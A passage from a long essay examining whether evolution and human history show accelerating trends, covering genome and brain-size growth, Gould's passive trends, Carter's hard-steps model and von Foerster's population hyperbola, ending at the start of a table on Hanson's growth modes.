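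So the five points don't rule out an origin on Earth, but the best-fitting line starts far too early. Bringing it down to 4.5 billion years would require a correction of 2.7, which implies dating errors of about 1.8 billion years. Statistical error alone is unlikely to explain this. Koonin's objection that the rate changed is more fundamental.

Juckett (2026) revived the argument in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, using 25,987 genomes and several other measures, including the number of genes, the energy needed to build a cell and cell volume. He extended seven trend lines back to simple starting points, such as a strand of 100 DNA letters. The lines reached those points 8.6 billion years ago on average, with individual dates ranging from 7.2 to 10.5 billion years ago.

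The larger sample is less informative than its size suggests, because more than 21,000 of the genomes come from bacteria and all the genomes together represent only about a dozen groups, each with one date of origin. The measures are also related, since a bigger cell takes more energy to build. Juckett calls the analysis speculative and states its main assumptions, which are that a living species keeps the complexity its group had when the group first evolved and that complexity grew at one rate from simple chemistry to the present. He prefers a constant rate because it is the simplest option. The agreement among his trend lines shows that several features of life grew together, but every starting date before the first cells depends on the assumption of a constant rate.

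Juckett's data also show that counting DNA gives different results from counting genes, because the number of genes rises almost in proportion to genome length in bacteria, but a tenfold longer genome in complex organisms has only about twice as many genes. Even Sharov and Gordon agree that genomes stop being a useful measure of complexity long before humans, because a mouse and a person are equally complex on their graph. They attribute the difference between mouse and person to the mind and turn to brain size, which they estimate doubled every 3.2 million years among hominids, about 100 times as fast as genomes.

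### Brain size relative to body size

A whale has a bigger brain than a person, largely because a whale is bigger. To compare animals of different sizes, the American scientist Harry Jerison (1973) used the formula

E = k · P^(2/3)

where E is the weight of the brain, P the weight of the body and k a number that differs between species. With weights in grams, k is about 0.12 for an average mammal. A person of 65 kilograms would then have a brain of about 190 grams. The real figure is about 1,350 grams, or seven times as much, and this ratio is the encephalization quotient.

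Jerison applied the formula to casts of the insides of fossil skulls. After the dinosaurs died out, relative brain size rose in many mammals of the northern continents but hardly rose among South America's native mammals while that continent was isolated, so even his series did not show a trend common to all mammals.

In 1983 the palaeontologist Dale Russell argued that the largest relative brain size known among animals from each period had grown exponentially. On his scale, where simple animals such as worms score 1, the maximum was about 40 among mammals 35 million years ago, 136 among early hominins 5 million years ago and 354 in *Homo sapiens*. The doubling time fell from about 17 million years to about 3.4 million, so by these figures recent growth was faster than exponential.

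However, the record rose more slowly after about 230 million years ago. Had the earlier rate continued, some animal would have reached the human level 60 million years ago. The record also passed from fish to early relatives of mammals, then to dinosaurs and primates. Such a record can rise quickly while most animals stay as they are.

### Which mammals grew larger brains

In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) tested whether mammals in general had followed the trend. They collected brain and body weights for 1,504 species and used the mammalian family tree to estimate how much relative brain size had changed along each branch. If relative brain size had tended to increase, the lineages that changed most should now have the largest brains for their bodies.

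This was true in only three orders, the primates, carnivores and rodents, and other mammals showed no trend. Bats changed especially slowly, at about 40 percent of the usual mammalian rate, possibly because a heavy brain is a burden in flight. In primates, brains grew along more than 80 percent of the branches and bodies along fewer than 65 percent, and the trend lasted more than 55 million years. The branch leading to humans changed at 23 times the usual rate. The method infers the past mainly from its outcome, so it could miss growth that later reversed, but the results don't support a general law of growing brains.

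Venditti and colleagues also found a fault in Jerison's formula. It gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the real relation curves, with brain weight rising about 44 percent less with body weight in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found a similar curve almost everywhere among 4,679 species in seven classes of animals. The formula therefore overestimates the expected brain size of big animals, which makes their actual brains seem small. Because mammals tended to get larger over time, the same error can distort trends in fossils.

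### How fast hominin brains grew

The human lineage is the clearest case of growth. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brain volume rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals over about 3 million years. Tripling from 450 to 1,350 is 1.58 doublings, so the average doubling time was 1.9 million years.

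That doubling time depends on the starting point. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* begins about 7 million years ago with brains of 350 cubic centimetres and ends with a peak of 1,499 late in the Old Stone Age, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 million years. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) report a trend across 233 skulls that implies a doubling time of 1.7 million years. All of these are far shorter than any doubling time for genomes, but an average rate doesn't show that growth was exponential.

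By Kurzweil's own figure, the human brain grew by a cubic inch every hundred thousand years, which is linear growth. At that rate, an *Australopithecus* brain would gain 30 cubic inches, or about 490 cubic centimetres, over 3 million years and reach only 940 cubic centimetres. If brain size instead doubled every 1.9 million years, it would grow by about one cubic inch per hundred thousand years at the start of that period and three at the end.

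The fossils follow neither curve closely. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies, grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals and found four phases. Brains changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, which covers 193 fossils going back 7.3 million years, also shows brain size staying almost constant, near or below 500 cubic centimetres, until about 2 million years ago.

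### Whether the growth was gradual

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that hominin brains grew over time within species, relative to body size. They grew faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. This contradicts a long-standing view that each species kept the same brain size throughout its existence, and that the average rose because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones. The researchers used 285 measurements of brain volume and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree, to allow for uncertainty about each fossil's age, weight and ancestry.

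The plateaus in Gingerich's series don't necessarily contradict this. Gingerich pooled all the skulls of each period, while Püschel and colleagues separated the species, and a pooled average can stay flat even when brain size changes within species. Ben-Dor and Barkai add that a weak but persistent push looks like random noise over short spans and a trend over long ones. They also cite an earlier analysis that attributed between 64 and 88 percent of the increase to growth within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises.

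Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested six models of evolution against 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. The models included a steady push in one direction, random drift, and fluctuation around a fixed average. The skulls gave almost no support to the steady push. Drift best explained the main change in the shape of the braincase, and fluctuation around a fixed average best explained its size in the line leading to *Homo sapiens*.

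This result weakens the case for constant selection for bigger brains, but it doesn't disprove the growth. Hubbe and Harvati measured the outside of the skull, had no reliable body weights, and had only six successive groups to represent our lineage. Their method also penalises complicated models, so it selects a simple one unless the evidence against it is strong. It selected a model with a fixed average size even though the braincase in their data grew from early *Homo* to *Homo heidelbergensis* and then shrank.

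Püschel and colleagues think the faster growth in later species fits a feedback in which bigger brains supported more culture or social life, which in turn favoured bigger brains. This is plausible, but acceleration alone can't establish it. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for brain size. In the model, brains grew because their development was genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, which selection did favour.

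Sustained growth of any trait seems to be rare. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements from 53 lineages, in which only 5 percent were best described as steady change in one direction. More sensitive methods raised this to 13 percent. The hominin brain's two million years of mostly upward change therefore look like an exception, which makes them a poor basis for a general rate of biological progress.

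Brains did not grow in every hominin lineage. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa at the same time as Neanderthals lived elsewhere, had a brain of between 465 and 610 cubic centimetres. Our own brains have shrunk since the last ice age. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* places the start of that decline less than 10,000 years ago.

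### What brain size reveals about ability

Brain volume is a fair guide to how much nervous tissue an animal can support, and brain tissue uses so much energy that natural selection is unlikely to maintain a large amount of it without some benefit. But volume is a much poorer guide to what the animal can do. For example, *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain no bigger than that of *Australopithecus*. Brain size relative to body size can also mislead, because an animal's encephalization quotient rises if its body shrinks while its brain stays the same.

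Counting nerve cells removes some of these problems. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her coworkers did this by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and an African elephant's has about 257 billion. But nearly all of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in reasoning and planning, has about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours.

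The cortical count ranks humans above elephants, as most people would expect, but choosing the cortex requires a view about which part of the brain matters for intelligence. Cell counts also leave out how the cells connect and what the animal has learned, and doubling the count does not mean doubling intelligence. Fossils preserve neither cells nor connections, so estimates for extinct species have to assume that their brains were built like those of living relatives.

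Learning matters most in our own species. Human brains have shrunk in the 10,000 years since farming spread, while people invented writing, mathematics and computers. Even at the average growth rate of the last 3 million years, brains would have grown by only about 5 cubic centimetres in that time.

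## Whether evolution tends to produce intelligence

Functional genomes and some brains grew over the history of life, but this does not establish a universal trajectory, in which complex systems anywhere tend to pass through the same stages. The largest size reached so far can increase even if evolution does not favor larger sizes, and what happened on Earth need not happen on other planets.

### Driven and passive trends

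Biologists call a trend "driven" if most lineages tend to change in the same direction. In a "passive" trend, lineages change in every direction, but a barrier limits how far they can go in one of them.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) that the rise of complexity was passive. The first living things were about as simple as life can be, close to a minimum he called the "left wall" of complexity, so their descendants had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Even if later lineages became simpler as often as they became more complex, the maximum complexity of life would tend to rise over time. Most life would stay near the wall, and bacteria are still the most common form of life.

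Gould compared this process to a drunkard's walk beside a wall. If the steps are equal in size, the typical distance from the wall grows as the square root of the number of steps, so getting twice as far takes four times as long. A wandering lineage therefore tends to move away from the wall more and more slowly. The greatest distance reached by any lineage can grow faster if the number of lineages grows, because more walkers make an extreme one more likely.

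If the trend is driven, most lineages with big brains should evolve bigger ones, whereas if it is passive, a lineage far from the lower limit on intelligence is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

Daniel McShea proposed ways to distinguish passive trends from driven ones. The simplest is to check whether the least complex members of a group have also become more complex, which would suggest a driven trend. Life as a whole doesn't show this pattern, since bacteria still exist. Another test compares ancestors well above the minimum possible complexity with their descendants, and counts the increases and decreases. Similar numbers suggest a passive trend. The subclade test looks at a smaller group far from the minimum. If the trend is passive, the group's members should spread about equally towards lower and higher complexity, whereas a long tail towards higher complexity suggests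 a driven trend.

Studies of whether evolution tends towards complexity conflict. Gould cited two that found no such tendency, McShea's of mammal backbones and George Boyajian's of ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid. McShea's *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996) then distinguished four types of complexity: the number of different kinds of parts, the number of different kinds of interactions, and the number of levels of organisation in each. For animals as a whole, he found good evidence of an increase in only one type, and only early in the last 540 million years.

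Later studies found more evidence of directional change. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applied McShea's tests to photosynthetic bacteria and reported a driven trend, even though bacteria are Gould's example of life that stayed near minimum complexity. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* found sustained, directional change in mammal backbones. However, *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, which included the extinct relatives of mammals, rejected both a random walk and a steady trend. It found that backbone complexity stayed near one level for a long time and then shifted to another.

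Whether a trend is driven therefore depends on the group and the measure, and backbone complexity does not measure intelligence. The closest evidence on intelligence comes from Venditti and colleagues, who found that relative brain size tended to grow in only three orders of mammals. A passive trend could still produce intelligence eventually, but not on a regular timetable.

### Convergence and its limits

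If evolution tends to produce intelligence, it should have done so more than once. Unrelated lineages often evolve the same solution separately, which biologists call convergence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately. Marsupials and placental mammals both produced sabre-toothed predators, and image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has documented many cases of convergence and argues that they show something like humans was bound to appear.

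Complex brains may also have evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 310 million years ago and had a small brain. In 2025 the neuroscientist Fernando García-Moreno and his coworkers compared the developing brains of chicks, geckos and mice. Sensory circuits that do similar work in birds and mammals formed at different times and in different regions, which suggests that the two groups evolved them separately. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that crows use tools, as do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans was probably a tiny marine worm. They conclude that the basic abilities behind human intelligence existed in other animals before humans appeared.

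The astronomer Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, replies that human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build a radio telescope, arose only once. He calls the opposing view the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the film in which apes take over the role humans left empty. He argues that if that role were generally available, species on separate continents should have evolved to fill it, as separate species evolved into sabre-toothed predators, but none did. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and have not developed this ability.

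Lineweaver also thinks that hindsight distorts the record of brain size, as it does the milestone lists, because we chose to measure a trait in which humans are extreme. A plot of nose length among the elephant's ancestors would show a similar rise. But hindsight does not explain why brains also grew in birds and dolphins.

Lineweaver argues that the animals in those cases were less independent than they look. Lineages that evolved eyes separately had shared some 3.5 billion years of evolution before spending about 500 million years apart, so their eyes evolved from the same genes and light-sensitive proteins. Big brains likewise evolved from nerve cells and genes that the lineages already shared. This makes convergence on Earth weak evidence about other planets. But it also implies that large brains may be fairly easy to evolve once animals with nervous systems exist, in which case the difficult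 part came earlier.

That only one species builds telescopes is also weaker evidence than it seems. The first species to do so would initially be alone, and people have had radio for little more than a century. If such species arose independently every 20 million years on average, the first would almost certainly find no others. The first species might also prevent later ones from arising. Mills and colleagues mention that modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, removing another species with human-like intelligence.

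Mussini notes in *Children of time* that estimates of the number of civilisations elsewhere often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off. Miles, in the Philosophy Now essay *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, calls it a one-in-a-billion event because only one animal species in more than a billion achieved it. But that is a rate per species. If each of a billion species had an independent one-in-a-billion chance, about 63 percent of planets like ours would produce at least one species with human-like intelligence.

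Gould argues from particular accidents that evolution is unpredictable. Humans would not exist if a rare Cambrian swimmer had left no descendants, if one group of fish had lacked fins strong enough to bear weight on land, or if an asteroid had missed the Earth 65 million years ago. These examples show that *Homo sapiens* was improbable, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence in general was, because, as Carl Sagan argued against the biologist Ernst Mayr, many individually unlikely routes could add up to a good chance of something similar evolving.

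### Why hard steps should be evenly spaced

The dates of the major events are another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, while the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains that these timescales should be unrelated, because evolution and the burning of hydrogen are different processes.

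Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If the two timescales were similar, that would be an unlikely coincidence. If intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do usually produce it late. Carter chose the third explanation and attributed the delay to one or more hard steps, each expected to take much longer than the time available.

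The economist Robin Hanson later stressed that such steps should be roughly evenly spaced. To see why, suppose that n hard steps must happen in order within a habitable time T. Step i has a constant, tiny chance λᵢ · dt of happening in any short interval dt once the step before it is complete. Each step is so unlikely that the chance of still waiting for it stays close to 1 throughout. The probability that the steps happen within short intervals at the times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is therefore approximately

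λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λₙ · dt₁ · dt₂ · … · dtₙ

This probability does not depend on the times, so among planets that succeed by time T, every ordered set of n times is equally likely. It is as if someone had thrown n darts at random at a line of length T and numbered them from left to right.

The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, including the piece after the last dart. To find the average length of a piece, bend the line into a circle and treat the join as one more random dart. Now n + 1 random points cut the circle into n + 1 arcs, and nothing distinguishes one arc from another. All the pieces must have the same average length, and together they add up to T, so

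expected gap = T/(n + 1)

The result does not depend on the rates λ. Suppose one step would take a trillion years on average and another would take a billion trillion. On the rare planets where both succeed, they take the same time on average. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how hard a step was from the length of the gap.

If n = 5 and T = 5.5 billion years, the expected gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years. This T is the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years plus another billion before the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable for complex life. The table compares the expected times with the dates of five commonly proposed hard steps. The dates for life and photosynthesis are the latest the evidence allows.

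| Step | Expected, billions of years after the Earth formed | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 0.92 | by 0.8 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1.83 | by 2.1 |
| Complex cells | 2.75 | 2.7 |
| Animals | 3.67 | 3.9 |
| Humans | 4.58 | 4.5 |

The agreement is striking, but slightly closer than chance would usually produce. The gaps are equal only on average, and chance should make them quite uneven on any one planet. Mills and colleagues find that the longest of the four gaps between these five steps is only two to three times the shortest. Under the dart model, the gaps would be that even on at most about one planet in ten.

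One reason may be that people choose steps partly because they fit. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, noticed that two of the Earth's four geological eons lasted about twice as long as the others, and suggested that each long eon contained two hard steps and each short eon contained one. This gives six steps at fairly even intervals, but steps chosen this way aren't independent evidence for even spacing.

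The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable, because the time left should be about T/(n + 1) too. Carter inferred one or two hard steps when he thought 5 billion years remained, and between four and eight when he assumed 1 billion. Some climate models now allow 1.9 billion years, which would lower the best estimate to two or three.

### Even spacing and acceleration

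Hard-step lists and milestone lists describe the same history, but the gaps between events are roughly even in hard-step lists and shrink over time in milestone lists. The steps in the table are about 1.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.6 billion years apart, which is not steady acceleration.

The lists differ mainly in what they include after the first animals. Modis's list continues with mammals, primates and apes, while supporters of hard steps usually count only the arrival of human intelligence. Milestones get closer together over time if every notable ancestor counts, but are evenly spaced if the list is limited to innovations that seem almost unrepeatable.

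Both patterns could be real if easy steps came faster and faster in the gaps between hard ones. But if the great transitions were hard steps, their dates would depend on how long the planet stays habitable and how many steps there are. Even if better genes or brains made the next hard step a thousand times more likely, its expected date on a planet where all the steps occurred would not change, as long as the step remained hard. A growth curve fitted to those dates would therefore not measure how quickly life was improving.

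### What observers can infer from their own history

Carter's argument relies on observer selection. Whether intelligent life arises on every Earth-like planet or on only one in a trillion, observers will look back on an unbroken series of successes, from the first cells to their own brains, because planets where the series broke off have no observers. On this reasoning, we can't infer from our own history how likely intelligence is to evolve. The same applies to Kurzweil's epochs, since anyone who can draw up such a list must live on a planet where brains and technology appeared.

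Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, asked what can be learned from the dates after accounting for this effect. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they began with no opinion about the order of magnitude of the average waiting time, allowing anything from minutes (about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide) to 10¹⁹ years.

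They then updated these probabilities with the dates of the transitions. For all four transitions, the initial assumptions gave an 18 percent probability that a planet like ours has more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence. The dates reduced this to 0.03 percent. If complex cells typically took a million years to evolve, they would probably not have taken 2 billion here, so the dates are strong evidence against short waiting times. The dates can't rule out extremely long waiting times, because observers exist only where the transitions happened in time.

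The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends on the longest waiting time one is willing to consider. If there are three transitions and the limit is about 40 billion years, there is a 10 percent probability that a planet like ours has more than a 10 percent chance of evolving intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a limit that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. Their objection is fair, but it also means that the most extreme estimates of rarity depend more on the initial assumptions than on the fossil evidence.

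Some philosophers think our existence is evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that we exist makes a universe more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. This would reverse Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result and favour short waiting times. They object that the assumption would also make an enormous or infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence. They don't resolve the dispute, so their conclusion depends on rejecting the assumption.

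In *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022), a review of their study, Lineweaver agrees that human-like intelligence is probably rare but questions the method. Complex cells, sex and human-like intelligence are landmarks of our own branch of life, and he sees no reason to expect them elsewhere. He compares the calculation to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when it will happen on other planets. If he is right, the idea of a universal trajectory fails for a more basic reason than low odds, because life would have no standard sequence of steps to complete.

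### Whether the environment set the timetable

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly because he could think of no reason for a long delay on Earth. Mills and colleagues argue that there was a geological reason, since the environment could not support animals like us for most of Earth's history.

Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the Earth's history, and reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. Complex cells probably needed no more than 0.4 percent of today's level, but people need more than half of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need nearly 90 percent. On this account, we appeared late because conditions became suitable late, and intelligence may be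 much more likely than Carter thought.

Mills and colleagues must also explain why each proposed hard step seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Plants and most algae descend from a cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

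A step in evolution could be unique without being improbable, because the first success can prevent a second. The first cells to release oxygen may have outcompeted later rivals before those rivals had perfected the chemistry. The oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life began, which could explain why life does not start again today.

These explanations are plausible, but Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps. Oxygen does not explain the first two steps on the list well, and it may not explain the appearance of animals either. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. The air was also suitable for humans about 400 million years before they existed. Mills and colleagues suggest that other conditions, such as nutrients and temperature, also mattered, but nobody has yet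 worked out everything each step required.

Moreover, the oxygen came from living things, and Carter had already argued that its rise should count as part of biological evolution, perhaps as the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. They accept that if it was not, improbable geological steps would replace improbable biological ones.

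Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the oxygen explanation by adding two constraints to their model: land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels rose, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. This made short waiting times more probable, but there was still a more than 60 percent probability that a planet has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing intelligence. This result again depends on the starting assumption that waiting times could be extremely long.

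The environmental account gives more reason than Carter's to hope that intelligence is common, but it does not support a law of acceleration. If oxygen determined when the major transitions happened, their dates reflect the chemistry of Earth's air and rocks. A planet with different volcanoes or oceans could follow the same sequence much faster, much more slowly, or not at all.

### What life elsewhere would add

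The most useful discovery would be a second, independent origin of life. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, it would rule out the extremely long waiting times for life that no date from Earth's history can exclude, but it would reveal little about the later steps. Life on Mars might not count as a second origin, because rocks have travelled between Mars and the Earth and Martian life could be related to ours.

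Distant planets could provide a larger sample. If life is common but the later steps are hard, astronomers should find many atmospheres with signs of simple life but few rich in oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Comparing planets of different ages would also help show whether the stages follow a regular timetable, which is impossible to learn from Earth alone.

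Red dwarf stars provide another test of the hard-steps model. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so with five steps, ten times as much habitable time would make success 100,000 times as likely. Red dwarfs can last a trillion years, yet we orbit a much shorter-lived star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something must make planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. If those planets turn out to be as suitable as Earth, that would be strong evidence against the model.

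The "Great Filter" is Hanson's name for whatever prevents lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. If life began independently on Mars, the origin of life is probably not the main obstacle, which makes it more likely that the obstacle lies in our future. This inference assumes that the apparent absence of other civilisations needs explaining. Mills and colleagues point out that most researchers who search for other civilisations are not surprised to have found none, because they have examined so little of the sky.

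## World population and economic output over the long run

Human brains have shrunk slightly since farming spread, so brain size can't be used to track the growth of human abilities over the last 10,000 years. Most researchers have used population or economic output instead. Both have clear units, and researchers agree much more about what to count than they do with milestones.

### What population and output measure

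For most of history, people lived close to subsistence. If somebody found a better way to grow grain, more children survived, and the population rose until the average person was about as poor as before. Economists call this the Malthusian condition. While it held, new abilities mostly increased the number of people, not their wealth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses this argument to justify population as a measure of what humanity could do. In the last century or two, wealth has grown faster than population, so he prefers world product, the market value of all goods and services. Neither measure reflects only problem-solving, since a mild climate or a new crop could also raise both.

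The figures before about 1800 are uncertain. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses error margins from a historical database: 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Historians' totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but that is partly because historians copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

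Estimates of output require more guesswork than estimates of population. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person per year, so his output figures for that period are population multiplied by 400. He also found an apparent error in a population estimate that Hanson relies on. The estimate is half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, but the area and population density given in the original source multiply to 9.65 million.

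### Von Foerster's formula

In 1960 three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted them with the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. With an exponent so close to 1, this is almost the simplest hyperbola. The typical deviation from the estimates was only 7 percent. The formula reaches infinity in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. They named the day as Friday, 13 November, which was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

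Von Foerster and colleagues reversed the usual theory of populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as they multiply. People can communicate and form what they called coalitions against nature. A larger coalition may be more effective, in which case growth speeds up as numbers rise.

In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot didn't expect the population to become infinite, and they recommended families of just over two children to keep it from growing toward that point. They also ran their population formula backwards for fun, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Sharov's line through five genomes has the same fault to a lesser degree, because extending it backwards puts the origin of life before Earth formed.

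About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives the United Nations figure for October 2025 as 8.25 billion, up 69 million from the previous year. The table compares the formula with the recorded figures.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | about 190 million |
| 1700 | 580 million | about 600 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
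| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| October 2025 | about 165 billion | 8.25 billion |

The growth rate fell below the formula long before the totals did, so a good fit to the totals gave little warning of the failure. According to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 percent a year and fell below 1 percent by 2020. The formula required about 1.6 percent in 1963 and about 15 percent in 2020. Population was therefore growing faster than the formula required in the early 1960s, and this early lead kept the slowdown from showing in the totals for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the article and its end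 date.

Population growth is still slowing. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

### How much of history the hyperbola fits

The estimate of 190 million in the first row of the table is twice what the formula gives. It comes from a curve that Yakovenko (2025) fitted to current data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Von Foerster and colleagues could get a deviation of 7 percent only because their estimates for the first century were much lower.

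The physicist Yakovenko finds that world population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. It then grew somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and population began to follow a second hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030 and fits the data until about 2000.

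These dates cast doubt on the 1960 article's claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. By Yakovenko's figures, a prediction made in 1600 with good data would have been off by more than a thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that von Foerster's formula, which supposedly covered two thousand years, is the best description for only the first 290 years of the industrial era.

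Yakovenko replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations count passed that figure in October 2025. He used World Bank data, which are slightly lower, at 8.06 billion in 2023. With growth of 69 million a year, they too would have passed his peak around the end of 2025. His peak comes from a symmetrical formula borrowed from physics that has no terms for births or deaths.

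### Why more people might mean faster growth

Kremer's 1993 model of population and technology offers an explanation for the hyperbola. Each person in the model has some chance of producing a useful idea, and everybody can use an idea once it exists. A plough design, unlike a plough, doesn't wear out or run short when more farmers use it. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast.

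Let A be the level of technology and P the population. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, so

dA/dt = c · P · A

where c is a constant. Under Malthusian conditions, population rises until income returns to subsistence, which makes P proportional to A. Population then has the same growth rate as technology, and

dP/dt = c · P²

This is the feedback equation with e = 1, and its solution is the simplest hyperbola. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before because twice as many people are having ideas.

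Hyperbolic growth requires both halves of the loop, and lower birth rates remove the second. When parents use extra income to raise fewer children with more schooling, better technology raises incomes but not population. If population levels off, the first equation gives technology a constant growth rate, so growth becomes exponential. If ideas also get harder to find, progress is slower still. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that in such models even exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the fall in population growth as cancelling the singularity.

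Kremer tested the model on population figures going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated the feedback exponent at 1.03 in one regression and 1.22 in another that stopped in 1960, both close to the value the theory requires. The theory's mathematical form matters as much as the data. Kremer had adapted an earlier model by Ronald Lee, in which population and technology also reinforce each other, but Lee wrote the relationship differently, and his solutions are double exponentials, which never become infinite.

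*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola, as an approximation, from a rule in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population. The approximation holds only while population has a small effect on the growth rate, but the hyperbola appears only when that effect is large, so the derivation fails.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson doubted that history followed one smooth curve. He fitted world product since 2 million BC with a sequence of exponentials, which he called growth modes. In his preferred version, an extra parameter for each transition sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because both needed the same land, while the shift to industry was gradual because industry and farming helped each other.

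The speed-ups in this table follow from his doubling times. The last column shows how much each mode raised output above what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
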